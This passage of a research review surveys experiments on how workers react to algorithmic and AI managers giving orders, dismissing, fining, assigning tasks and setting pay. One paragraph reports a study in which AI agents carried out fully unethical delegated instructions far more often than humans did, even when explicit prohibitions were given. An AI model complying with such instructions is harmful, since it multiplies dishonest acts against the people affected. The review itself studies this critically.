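Neither team measured whether participants thought the supervisor was entitled to give orders. McGuire and De Cremer (2022), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, came closer by measuring how legitimate participants considered a leader's decision. Participants joined a simulated organisation as employees, and a leader settled a moral dilemma about which company to accept as a sponsor. The leader was an algorithm, a human or a human known to be humble. Participants considered the algorithm's decision less fair, trustworthy and legitimate, which made them less willing to accept it and lowered their opinion of the organisation. The humble leader did no better than the ordinary one, so McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer a human leader mainly for being human. The third experiment by Lanz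 and colleagues suggests a limit to this preference, since a human with little empathy or foresight had no more influence than the AI. McGuire and De Cremer's participants also judged a decision that the leader had already made, so they had no order to carry out.

People can care more about who made a decision than about what was decided. In *AI Leadership*, an online study of leadership decisions, people in leadership positions preferred the AI's decisions when they did not know the source, but preferred human leaders when they knew it.

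### When the human has no rank either

The best evidence that AI does not generally lack authority comes from an experiment with real money. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed each of 977 Americans 20 coins worth ten cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button. A rule told participants to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty. When ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when another user of the survey platform had chosen it. The data rule out a gap of more than about seven percentage points.

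This result shows that people do not automatically discount a rule because it comes from a machine. But the human in this experiment was a stranger with no position over the participants, whereas Davie was their boss. Krügel and colleagues similarly found that people facing an ethical dilemma followed moral advice from an algorithm modelled on impartial human advisers as much as they followed a human adviser. People favour the human over the machine when the human has a rank, as a supervisor, a team leader or, in the experiments with robots, a scientist in charge. Holding a post may add more to a human's authority than to a machine's. De Cremer and McGuire, in *Human-algorithm collaboration works best if humans lead*, likewise conclude that employees believe humans should lead and algorithms should follow.

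The difference may have causes other than rank. The coin rule had no moral content, and nobody assessed the participants. ChatGPT was also a familiar product when they took part in December 2025, while CompNet was an invented program they had never used. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to vary both the sender's rank and the morality of the instruction, with real money at stake. *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) outlines three planned experiments that would examine part of this question. They would compare human and AI leaders in text and as avatars, and vary how experienced and how formal an AI avatar looks. The researchers expect legitimacy and the sense of dealing with someone present to explain any differences. Cao and colleagues' experiments with robot leaders already support the prediction about legitimacy.

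### What this means for employers

Replacing a human supervisor with an AI gives little protection against unethical orders. In the first and fourth experiments by Lanz and colleagues, unethical instructions from the AI still influenced participants about three-quarters as much as those from the human. A manager can press a few HR officers to discriminate, but a program can send the same instruction to all of them at once, so it may do more damage in total even if it influences each person less.

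A company that wants staff to follow an ethical request would probably do better to have a manager send it and take an interest in the response. The same arrangement could also make staff more likely to follow an unethical instruction. If the human in the loop is a manager who forwards a program's instructions without checking them, the manager gives the instructions more authority without judging whether staff should follow them.

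Replacing human subordinates with AI as well could remove the remaining resistance to unethical instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people delegated tasks, and AI agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

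## Dismissals, fines and redistribution decided by an algorithm

Since workers cannot refuse a dismissal or a fine, researchers study how they react to it, for example by feeling wronged, working less or retaliating. Three experiments measured such reactions to decisions made by a human or an algorithm in a paid task. Workers reacted less badly to dismissal by an algorithm than by a human boss. People who had to let a human or an algorithm divide their earnings mostly chose the algorithm, but then rated human decisions slightly higher. People who had broken a rule thought a mild fine was fairer from a human than from a computer, but only when they knew that the human could have chosen a harsher one.

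Most of these results fit the explanation that people react to a decision-maker's apparent intentions as well as to the outcome, and that they don't see machines as malicious or merciful.

### Dismissal by an algorithm or a boss

*An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* (Corgnet, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which either a human boss or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss from a paid task. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while the boss could dismiss either. Corgnet measured reactions through both the workers' performance and questionnaires, so the findings do not depend only on what workers said they felt.

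Dismissed workers reacted more negatively to the boss's decision than to the algorithm's across a broad range of tasks. The range matters because a result from one task might only have shown that people trust software to judge that kind of work. Corgnet also found that spitefulness made the reaction to human decisions more negative. That makes sense if workers react partly out of a wish to get even, which they can't do with a program.

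Research on preferences would have suggested the opposite result. In the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, people preferred humans for decisions that seem to call for personal treatment, and most people would probably count dismissal among these. But the workers in Corgnet's laboratory differed only in their output, with no careers or family circumstances for a boss to consider, and people readily accept that a machine can compare two figures.

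Corgnet concludes that algorithms could help reduce negative reactions to dismissals. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the algorithm was not only a machine but also followed a fixed rule based on merit, while the boss was free to choose. A worker dismissed by the algorithm knew she had produced less than her colleague, whereas one dismissed by the boss might have produced more, and could suspect another motive even if she had produced less. Workers may therefore have been reacting to the boss's freedom to choose, and might have taken dismissal just as calmly from a human who had to apply the same rule.

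### Choosing who divides the money

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied decisions about how two people should share what they have earned, which, unlike a dismissal based on output, have no correct answer. Their online experiment had 212 participants, nearly all students from the University of Hamburg's subject pool, who earned €8.72 on average.

Participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, which people tend to reward differently. They could win 100 tokens on a coin toss (luck), up to 200 by counting the zeros in two grids of digits within 15 seconds (effort), and another 100 by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). Each kind of token was worth between 1 and 6 cents, but nobody knew the rates until the end, so participants had to treat all three kinds as important.

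Chugunova and Luhan then put participants in pairs, showed them what both had earned, and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If they disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random. Each participant did this six times, with different partners. The human was another participant who received a flat €10 and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm drew on a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany had said what they considered fair, and it chose each option with a probability equal to the share of respondents who had chosen it. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other none, the algorithm left the tokens alone with a probability of 76% and split them equally with a probability of 22%.

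Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to choose it mainly to avoid a biased human, and tested this by creating an arbitrary source of bias. Everyone first picked a favourite from two paintings, and psychologists have long known that people may favour those who share a preference even this trivial. For some participants, their partner and the human who might decide learned which painting they had picked. These participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time, almost the same as those whose choice stayed secret, and it made no difference whether the human shared their taste or their partner's. They had noticed the risk of bias, however, since they rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale.

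Participants knew that the algorithm used the views of several hundred people, whereas the human was one stranger who might have unusual ideas about fairness. The 63% who chose the algorithm may therefore have been avoiding that risk rather than showing a preference for machines as such. Chugunova and Luhan point out that cautious participants were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A better test would have offered a third option, such as a panel of several hundred humans.

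People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent chose the human decision-maker a little more often, while those who had been luckier in the coin toss did not. The first group may have hoped that a person would recognise that they deserved the money, but the human decision-makers split tokens more equally than the algorithm did.

After learning all six outcomes, participants rated how satisfied they were with each and how fair it was. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on both scales, after adjustment for how many tokens they had gained or lost. Other things mattered much more:

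| Feature of the decision | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A human made it | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| It followed no consistent principle | −0.78 | −1.38 |

A decision counted as inconsistent if it matched none of the usual principles, such as sharing everything equally, equalising only what came from luck, or letting everyone keep what they had. The algorithm made inconsistent decisions more often (13%, compared with 3% for the humans) because it drew its answer for each kind of token separately. It could therefore equalise earnings from counting but leave coin-toss winnings unchanged, which is hard to defend on any view. Participants disliked inconsistent decisions equally whether the algorithm or a human made them, but they tolerated decisions that followed a principle other than their own.

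The human's advantage in the ratings is small and not very robust. Chugunova and Luhan also ran versions in which another 134 people had no say in who decided. When they analysed all participants together, the advantage fell to 0.12 points for fairness, too little to distinguish from zero, and to 0.17 for satisfaction. By contrast, the preference for the algorithm was clear in every comparison.

Timing helps explain why the same people preferred the algorithm but rated the human higher. They chose before they knew the outcome, when a predictable procedure is attractive, and gave their ratings after seeing what somebody had decided about them, when they might feel grateful or offended. A company that asks workers in advance whether they want software to allocate bonuses may therefore learn little about how they will feel afterwards.

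### Fines from a computer and from a person

*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), an experiment on fines, shows more precisely what people credit a human for. It used a public-good game in which each group had four contributors and an observer. Each contributor received 200 points and decided how many to put into a common project. Every point in the project paid half a point to each of the four, so everyone gained if all contributed, but each person gained by holding back.

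Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 points had to pay a fine. Before the fine, someone who gave 100 was 50 points better off than if she had contributed everything, because she kept 100 points and received 50 fewer from the project. A fine of 95 points left her 45 worse off. Rule-breakers chose whether the computer or the observer would fine them, and then rated how fair the fine was. Participants played 20 rounds in changing groups and were paid 3.7 cents a point for one round drawn at random.

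Locci and Massoni ran three versions of the game, which differed in what participants knew about the fine and in whether the observer had any discretion. The table uses the fine for contributing 100 points as an example. Its last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed between ratings of the human's and the computer's mild fines.

| Version | Computer | Human observer | Mild fine rated fairer from the human? |
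|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | Deducts 95 | Deducts 95 | No (24%) |
| Two known fines | Deducts 95 or 150 at random | Chooses 95 or 150 | Yes (0.02%) |
| Unknown fine | Deducts "some points" | Deducts "some points" | No (26%) |

Participants gave a human observer credit for a mild fine only in the version with two known fines. With a fixed fine, the observer had no choice, so participants had no reason to thank him. With an unknown fine, they could not tell that he had spared them anything. People seem to value leniency from a human when they know both that he had a choice and what the harsher option was.

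There is weaker evidence for the reverse effect, that people resent a human who chooses the harsher fine. Participants rated the observer's severe fines as less fair when he had chosen between two known fines than when the fine was fixed, with no clear difference for the computer. But when Locci and Massoni compared the human directly with the computer, ratings of severe fines did not differ significantly in any of the three versions.

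Rule-breakers' choice of who imposed the fine also suggests that they were thinking about human motives. They preferred the computer when they had broken the rule badly and did not know how severe the fine would be. Someone who has kept most of her points at the others' expense has good reason to expect anger from a person but not from a computer. Observers were generally reluctant to delegate the punishment, but less so when they had no discretion over its size. They seem to have valued deciding on a punishment more than carrying out a rule.

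A weakness of this design is that participants rated only the punisher they had chosen. Those who chose the observer in the version with two known fines had probably hoped for leniency. If they got it, they may have been rating their own good judgement as much as the observer's. Assigning punishers at random would avoid this problem.

### How people read intentions into a result

The idea that people judge intentions as well as results is much older than research on algorithms. Corgnet cites Sally Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), which used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Many people reject a very low offer, even though they would gain by accepting it. Blount compared offers from a person who would keep the rest with offers generated by a random device, and found that people were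 willing to accept less from the device. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's *Testing theories of fairness* (2008), which Corgnet also cites, similarly found that people rewarded kindness and punished harm much less when chance had determined the other player's move.

Applied to a fine, the reasoning has several steps. A participant learns what she has to pay, and considers what else the decision-maker could have made her pay. If he chose the lower amount, she infers that he meant well, and if he chose the higher one, that he meant to hurt her. Her view of his intention then softens or sharpens her reaction to the fine itself. When a computer sets the fine, she stops after the first step. A simple formula expresses this:

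reaction = result + w × (result − average of the available results)

Here w is the weight she gives to intentions. For a machine, w is zero because she thinks machines have no intentions. None of the three experiments estimated w, so the 0.4 in this example is only an illustration.

With two known fines, the possible results are −95 and −150, which average −122.5. If the observer chooses the fine of 95, the result is 27.5 points better than the average, and the fined person's reaction is −95 + 0.4 × 27.5 = −84. Her reaction to the same fine from the computer is −95. If the observer chooses 150, the result is 27.5 points worse than the average, and her reaction is −150 − 0.4 × 27.5 = −161, compared with −150 for the computer. With a fixed fine, the only possible result equals the average, so the part of the formula about intentions is zero and losing 95 points feels the same from either. With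 an unknown fine, she has no average to compare the result with.

The formula reproduces the findings on mild fines in all three versions, but it also predicts that people will resent a human's harsh choice as much as they appreciate a lenient one. Locci and Massoni's comparison of human and computer does not support this prediction, possibly because rule-breakers knew they had done wrong and thought they deserved a harsh fine, in which case choosing one would not show malice.

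The dismissed workers in Corgnet's experiment had done nothing worse than produce less than a colleague, so they had more reason to take the boss's choice personally. If dismissal counts as −10 and keeping the job as 0, the average is −5. Dismissal then feels like −12 if the boss decides and −10 if the algorithm does. The formula also implies that a worker should feel better if the boss keeps her (+2) than if the algorithm does (0), because only the boss has shown her any favour.

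In the eleven consumer studies in *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), people reacted less positively to a favourable decision, such as an accepted application, when an algorithm rather than a human made it. The difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions. Managers had predicted otherwise. The paper proposes an explanation based on pride, whereas the formula is about gratitude. It suggests that people find it easier to believe they earned an acceptance on their own merits when a person made the decision.

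Chugunova and Luhan's ratings hint at the same pattern. Participants who had not lost tokens were 0.37 points more satisfied with the human than with the algorithm, but this advantage disappeared among those who had. We would expect this if people are grateful to a human for good results and blame him for bad ones. However, the difference was only weakly significant, and most of it vanished in the larger sample.

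### Where the explanation falls short

The formula treats a human who has no choice as equivalent to a machine, and the result for fixed fines supports this. That result suggests that Corgnet's workers took dismissal by the algorithm better mainly because the algorithm followed a rule. But a fine of three or four euros is weak evidence about dismissals, since people may expect a human boss to bend a rule when a job is at stake, or may blame him for agreeing to apply it. To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the machine, an experiment would need four groups, with a human and an algorithm each dismissing workers either by a fixed rule or at their own discretion. An algorithm with discretion was hard to imagine when Corgnet ran the experiment, but a language model that reads a file and gives a judgement now comes close to one. People might well see intentions in its decisions,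 so findings about simple rules may not apply to it.

People may also accept bad news from a machine because they think it is impartial, which is different from thinking it has no intentions. In six experiments, Chao and Choi (HKUST Business Review, 2026) asked more than 2,500 people to imagine a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, with a bonus or promotion at stake. When the decision went against them, participants thought it was fairer and were more willing to accept it if it came from an AI rather than a human manager. When it went in their favour, it made no difference who had decided. The AI's advantage disappeared when Chao and Choi reminded participants that algorithms often copy human biases.

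If people cared only about malice, that reminder should have had no effect, because even a biased program has no intent to hurt anyone. It did have an effect, so people probably also care whether the procedure treats them as it would treat anybody else. Chugunova and Luhan's participants, by contrast, did not choose the algorithm any more often when the human might be biased. But the possible bias in their experiment came from a shared taste in paintings, which is a milder threat than a manager who may side with a colleague in a dispute.

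Chao and Choi found a difference between AI and human decision-makers only for bad news, while the consumer studies in *Thumbs Up or Down* found it mostly for good news. The settings may explain this. In a dispute between colleagues, a manager who decides against someone has sided with the other person, so the loser can easily suspect ill will. A clerk who turns down a stranger's application has no obvious reason to dislike her, so she has little more reason to suspect ill will from him than from a program.

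In some settings, people think a decision is less fair when a machine makes it, whatever the result. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, found this for job applications in four studies, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found a similar gap for AI judges. Intentions cannot explain why someone who gets the job would think the procedure unfair. Applicants probably believe that whoever judges them should be able to notice what is particular about them, and they doubt that an algorithm can. In the three incentivised experiments, there was almost nothing particular for a human to notice, which helps explain why algorithms did comparatively well.

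### Who gets the blame instead

People who lose out when an algorithm decides may resent those who benefit, even if they don't resent the algorithm. Fleischman (2023), in *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm*, describes a Cornell University experiment in which pairs played a version of Tetris and either a person or an algorithm allocated the turns. Whichever allocated them, players who got fewer turns liked their partner less, although the partner had not decided anything. A firm that lets software assign the best shifts may avoid complaints about managers and still find that its workers get on worse with each other.

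People who choose to use a machine may escape blame for its decisions. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, decision-makers who delegated a decision to a machine avoided punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person. The researchers conclude that machines could give people a stronger incentive to pass on sensitive decisions. Yet somebody chose Corgnet's rule of dismissing the less productive worker, just as a company chooses to close couriers' accounts after ten late deliveries. A courier would have as much reason to be angry about a harsh rule as about a harsh manager, but it is harder to identify who chose the rule.

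Workers who take a dismissal less personally may also fail to challenge an unfair one. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) raises the same concern about pay and attributes workers' tolerance of lower pay to a muted emotional response to evaluation by AI.

### Giving a human the power to be lenient

Companies that want to keep a person involved often let software apply a rule and a manager make exceptions. Locci and Massoni's results suggest that workers will give the manager credit for leniency only if they know what penalty the rule would have imposed. A manager who has no power to change the standard penalty should get no more credit for confirming it than the program would.

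The formula also implies a drawback of such an arrangement. Suppose the rule sets a fine of 95 points and a manager may reduce it to 40, so that the average of the two is 67.5. If he reduces the fine, the worker's reaction is −40 + 11 = −29, better than the −40 she would feel if a program had set the same fine. If he refuses, her reaction is −95 − 11 = −106, worse than if there had been no manager to ask. Because he could have been lenient, the worker can take his refusal as a slight. Leaving aside the money that workers save, the manager in this example improves reactions on balance only if he reduces more than half of the fines. Giving reasons for a refusal might make the worker's reaction less negative, but none of the three experiments tested that.

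Workers could also be misled about how lenient a decision is. In the version with two known fines, 95 points seemed generous because 150 was possible. Participants in the version with a fixed fine paid the same 95 points but thought no better of the observer. A company could announce a severe maximum penalty that it never intends to impose, then have its managers "reduce" every case to the penalty it wanted. Workers would rate the managers more highly even though they paid as much as before.

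## Work assigned, rated and paid by an AI manager

Managers rarely dismiss or fine people, but they assign and judge work every day, and workers can respond by changing how hard they try. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had AI programs watch people work, rate them and set their pay. Workers under one program earned 40% less than those under human managers, but they considered their ratings just as fair and reported about the same motivation. In other experiments, people worked faster when a machine seemed to assign their tasks, or put in less effort when a machine would judge the result.

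### A pickaxe factory in Minecraft

Dong and colleagues built their workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up raw materials and turn them into tools. The 382 workers already played the game, so they had some idea of how good they were. Before starting, 8% described themselves as beginners, 61% as intermediate and 31% as advanced. They had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe, which takes several steps and allows different strategies. The manager put each worker in one of the same three classes, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Everyone did this three times, each time answering questions about their motivation before they saw their rating and about its fairness afterwards.

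The human managers were participants who had finished the training session first. They could watch any of their workers in the game, and they earned a flat 50 cents a round, so they gained nothing by being harsh. In two other groups, workers saw a robot figure and a label identifying their manager as an AI program. These programs did rate the workers, unlike the pretend algorithms in many studies. One followed rules based on how quickly a worker advanced through the series of tools that leads to an iron pickaxe, and the researchers had fitted it to human ratings. The other was a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of simple tests, trained on ratings that experienced crowdworkers gave to videos of people playing. In a fourth, hybrid group, human managers saw the rule-based program's recommendation before giving their own rating.

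| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with the program's advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based program | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision tree | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

Fairness ratings and motivation were not detectably different under the rule-based program than under human managers. The decision tree, which paid 60% less than the humans, lowered both. So there is a limit to what people tolerate, but the size of the pay gap may not be the only reason they reacted differently, because the two programs also judged the work differently.

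### How much the workers put up with

The 40% is a difference between groups, not a cut in any worker's pay. Each worker had the same manager throughout and could not see what the others earned. The human managers were also generous, calling 46% of workers advanced when only 31% had described themselves that way. The rule-based program differed from them more clearly in how seldom it rated workers above their own estimate. It did not clearly rate more workers below their estimate than the humans did. If pay had matched workers' own estimates, it would have averaged about 28 cents, and the program's average of 18 cents was about a third below that. Over three rounds, the program's workers earned only 33 cents less than the others, a difference of about 4% in total earnings once the $7.80 participation fee is included.

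The small stakes can't explain everything, because workers reacted differently to the same disappointing rating depending on whether it came from a human or a program. Under a human manager, a rating that matched the worker's own estimate scored 0.72 higher on fairness than one below it, and a rating above the estimate scored 1.30 higher. Under the rule-based program, these differences shrank to 0.31 and 0.61. This fits the explanation from the experiments on dismissals and fines that people do not read a machine's decision as a deliberate slight. Dong and colleagues attribute the result to a muted emotional response, but they infer this from questions about fairness and motivation and report no measure of emotion. Workers may also have assumed that a program could measure their speed better than they could.

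In the hybrid group, workers did not know that a program had advised their manager. They saw the same human figure and label as the human group, and their fairness ratings again depended on how the manager's verdict compared with their own. They thought the manager's ratings slightly less fair than workers in the human group did, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Who appeared to give the rating seems to have mattered more than where it came from. Because the managers often departed from the program's advice, this group does not show how workers would have reacted to human managers who paid as little as the program, 18 cents.

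### Pick lists in an Alibaba warehouse

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested how people reacted to a machine assigning work in their ordinary jobs. For 15 days in 2019, 50 workers in an Alibaba warehouse collected products from the shelves by following "pick lists" of about 20 items each. Half received their lists from a person, who seemed to have a say in who got which list. The other half scanned a barcode to get a list that an algorithm had apparently chosen. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, an algorithm had in fact set the lists for both groups.

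Workers rated assignments that seemed to come from an algorithm as fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large difference, and they picked 16% to 18% faster. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results. The workers were paid by the hour, so working faster did not earn them more. The gains were largest among those who cared most about fairness at work.

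Some lists have heavier items or require more walking, so pickers worry about how fairly a manager shares them out, as McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains. A machine would not favour friends, as a manager might. But it is unclear whether the apparent algorithm made one group faster or the human distributor made the other slower, because both arrangements were new to the workers, who had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. A warehouse that replaced such a pile with a scanner might gain much less than 16%.

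Bai and colleagues changed only who seemed to assign the work. When a company automates assignment, workers also get different tasks, possibly worse ones. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied 95 legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, who received 1,405 cases from either their managers or an algorithm. By the end of the year, the analysts had finished about 40% of the cases from managers. Assignment by the algorithm lowered that share by about 5 percentage points, although the evidence is only moderately strong (chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time). Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm lacked much of the managers' information about their staff. In such work, workers would have to respond very well to being assigned tasks by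 a machine to make up for its poorer choices.

AI can improve the quality of performance feedback, which helps employees do better, but telling them that the feedback came from an AI can make them do worse. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separated the two effects in a field experiment and found strong evidence of both. The label "algorithm" therefore seems to help when a machine hands out lists but hurt when it comments on someone's work.

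### When evaluation by a machine seems unfair

Earlier research found a similar difference between tasks. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018), 228 Americans read about a decision by a manager or an algorithm in September 2016. They considered the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy than the manager at hiring and evaluating people, partly because they thought it lacked intuition, and some felt that evaluation by a machine was dehumanising. Lee had expected them to consider the algorithm fairer at these tasks, which need human judgement, because it would leave less room for bias. They considered the algorithm and the manager equally fair at assigning and scheduling work.

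Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, call the objection to evaluation by algorithms "reductionism". People suspect that an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers and leaves out the context, so they think its decision rests on less accurate information than the same decision by a human. Newman and colleagues found this in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and in another experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation.

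Imagining an AI manager does not always make people more critical of it than working for one does, although Dong and colleagues argue that the idea of AI can put people off more than dealing with it. When Bai and colleagues asked Americans online to imagine that they were warehouse pickers, these participants too considered the algorithm fairer. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), people who did real work for an AI evaluator considered it less fair.

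Abel and colleagues asked 1,491 American volunteers in mid-2025 to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would judge how effective the message was, and others that an AI would. Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those who expected an AI judge spent 36 to 40 seconds (12% to 14%) less on writing. Volunteers who cared more spent just as long writing for either judge. Offering money for good messages did not close the gap.

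| Study | Machine's task | Imagined or experienced | Fairness compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Assigning and scheduling work | Imagined | Same |
| Lee | Hiring and evaluating people | Imagined | Lower |
| Bai and colleagues, online | Assigning pick lists | Imagined | Higher |
| Bai and colleagues, warehouse | Assigning pick lists | Experienced | Higher |
| Dong and colleagues, rule-based program | Rating progress in a game | Experienced | Same |
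| Dong and colleagues, decision tree | Rating progress in a game | Experienced | Lower |
| Abel and colleagues | Judging persuasive writing | Experienced | Lower |

The type of task explains these results better than whether people imagined or experienced the decision. A program can count the steps towards a pickaxe, but readers may differ about whether a message is moving. In the experiment by Abel and colleagues, unpaid volunteers rated the AI 0.35 standard deviations lower than human judges on fairness and 0.61 lower on its ability to find the most effective messages. Doubts about that ability accounted for about a quarter of the lost writing time among the less committed volunteers, more than doubts about fairness did. This makes sense, because extra effort is wasted on a judge who cannot recognise good work. Telling some volunteers that the AI would look for sympathy and emotional impact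 changed what they thought it valued, but did not make them trust it more or work longer. A week later, after learning how their messages did, volunteers still considered the AI less fair and less effective than human judges, even when it had judged their messages favourably.

Workers considered one Minecraft program less fair than the other even though both judged the same work, so the type of task cannot explain the difference. They judged the programs against their own estimates of their skill, and the decision tree fell short of those estimates more often. People also compare a machine with the human they think would otherwise do the job. A person handing out pick lists can play favourites but add little of value, whereas someone reading about an employee's evaluation may picture a manager who knows the employee well. Workers with a careless or biased manager might find a program better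 even for evaluations.

### What workers expect from a fixed rule

Automation can lower effort without making a procedure seem less fair. In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) gave 254 online workers 120 points each, with every point worth one cent, and asked how many they would give up. The points given up represented effort, and the manager received two points for each one. Workers who reached a threshold got a bonus of 120 points, which cost the manager nothing. In the automated version, the manager fixed the threshold in advance, while in the other version the manager set it after seeing how many points the worker had given up. The experiment tests the effect of a rigid rule, since no AI evaluated anyone, and a company could apply such a rule without a computer.

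On average, workers gave up about 62 points when the manager would look at their effort first and 51 under the fixed rule. Whether the manager or chance had selected the fixed rule made no significant difference. Workers also expected the threshold to be about 11 points lower under the fixed rule, which nearly matches their drop in effort, but managers set similar thresholds in both versions. Strobel suggests that workers expected managers to make up for the rule's rigidity by setting a lower threshold. But workers stated these expectations after choosing their effort and earned nothing for being right, so some may have given answers that justified their choice.

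About 84% of workers called the procedure fair when the manager decided afterwards, and 81% when the rule was fixed. This is weaker evidence of equal fairness than it appears, because each worker gave only a yes or no about the version that applied to them. Comparing the answers of 154 people with those of 86 others could easily miss a moderate difference. Even a modest difference in effort is easy to detect, because every worker chose an effort level for both versions.

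Workers in Strobel's experiment did not know where the threshold was. If Strobel's explanation is right, an employer could avoid much of the loss by announcing the threshold. A courier who knows that she needs 40 deliveries for a bonus has no reason to guess that she needs 30. However, workers may stop once they reach an announced threshold.

### What workers say and what they do

In an experiment in Vienna, a human manager's demands made people feel less motivated but produced more work. For *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) paid 244 people, nearly all students, to drag sliders on a screen to the midpoint of a line in five 90-second rounds. In each round, either a human who profited from their work or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. Workers who missed the minimum earned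 nothing for that round. The algorithm decided at random, but nobody told the workers this.

Workers placed about 28 sliders on average. They placed 2.4 more when the human imposed a minimum than when the human did not, but output was the same whether or not the algorithm imposed one. Workers reported lower motivation when the human imposed a minimum (3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 without one), while under the algorithm it was 3.8 either way. Someone who relied only on the questionnaire would have concluded that control by the human was harmful and control by the algorithm was not.

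The output figures do not show that a human is better at getting people to work. Workers who were set a minimum did equally well whoever had imposed it, and only those whom a human had left free lagged behind. Workers in the human group had also been slower in a trial round before anyone had a manager (21.8 sliders, compared with 23.6). And since the humans chose when to impose a minimum, the rounds with and without one may have differed in other ways. The gap between stated motivation and output is the more useful finding, and it bears on the Minecraft experiment. Dong and colleagues measured motivation by asking workers about their enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice. The workers did not report being less motivated, but they may still have worked less hard.

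Measuring only the quantity of work can also mislead researchers and companies. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that people produced more in an online job when they knew that an AI would judge them, but the work was lower in quality for a given quantity. They also used outside tools such as language models more often, although this did not seem to explain the change.

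### Low pay without complaints

Dong and colleagues regard their result as bad news. Workers' anger, complaints and slacking normally limit how little an employer can pay. If workers do not take a program's low rating personally, that limit weakens, and the program can become what the researchers call an instrument of "silent exploitation". They want auditors to check whether a system suppresses these reactions, as well as whether it is accurate and efficient. The concern is greatest where a worker's performance cannot be measured with certainty, because no independent figure would then expose the underpayment. Both programs rated people lower than the human managers did, even though neither was designed to save money and both drew on human judgements.

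However, the experiment made it easy for workers to stay silent. They could not talk to each other, and the researchers had switched off the chat between human managers and workers so that the human and AI groups would be comparable. The session took about 40 minutes, and most participants were young men. In a real company, workers would sooner or later compare their pay, and some would remember what they had earned under a human. The result therefore shows that workers with no basis for comparison feel less wronged by a program than by a human manager, and the danger is greatest in jobs where people work alone, such as courier work. Telling workers how the program has rated everyone else would give them a basis for comparison, but not a way to contest their own rating.

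The program set pay 11 cents lower than human managers did without its advice. Managers who saw the advice restored 8 of those cents, which supports keeping a human involved who has real power to change the rating. But these managers were not spending their own money and had no budget to keep to. A manager with a target for labour costs might follow the program's advice more closely, and workers would then see a human decision without knowing that a program had shaped it.

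## Speaking before a decision, after it, or not at all

Workers in the Minecraft experiment could not dispute their ratings. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people are affected by being able to speak to whoever is making a decision about them. The best-known finding, the "voice effect", is that people consider a procedure fairer if they have had a say in it. The decision-makers in the studies below were human.

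The instrumental account of why people want to speak before a decision goes back to *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They argued that people want control over the information a judge or manager considers because it improves their chances of getting the result they want. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation, the group-value account, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that an invitation to speak shows people that those in charge respect their opinions and regard them as full members of the group. Experiments on hearings before an AI judge address whether a program can show this kind of respect.

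### A goal of ten timetables

The two accounts disagree about a hearing that comes too late to change anything. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* with 179 male students, who worked out course schedules. Everyone ended up with the same goal of ten schedules in 15 minutes. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, and others gave theirs after the experimenter had set it and told them their views would not change it. The rest had no chance to speak.

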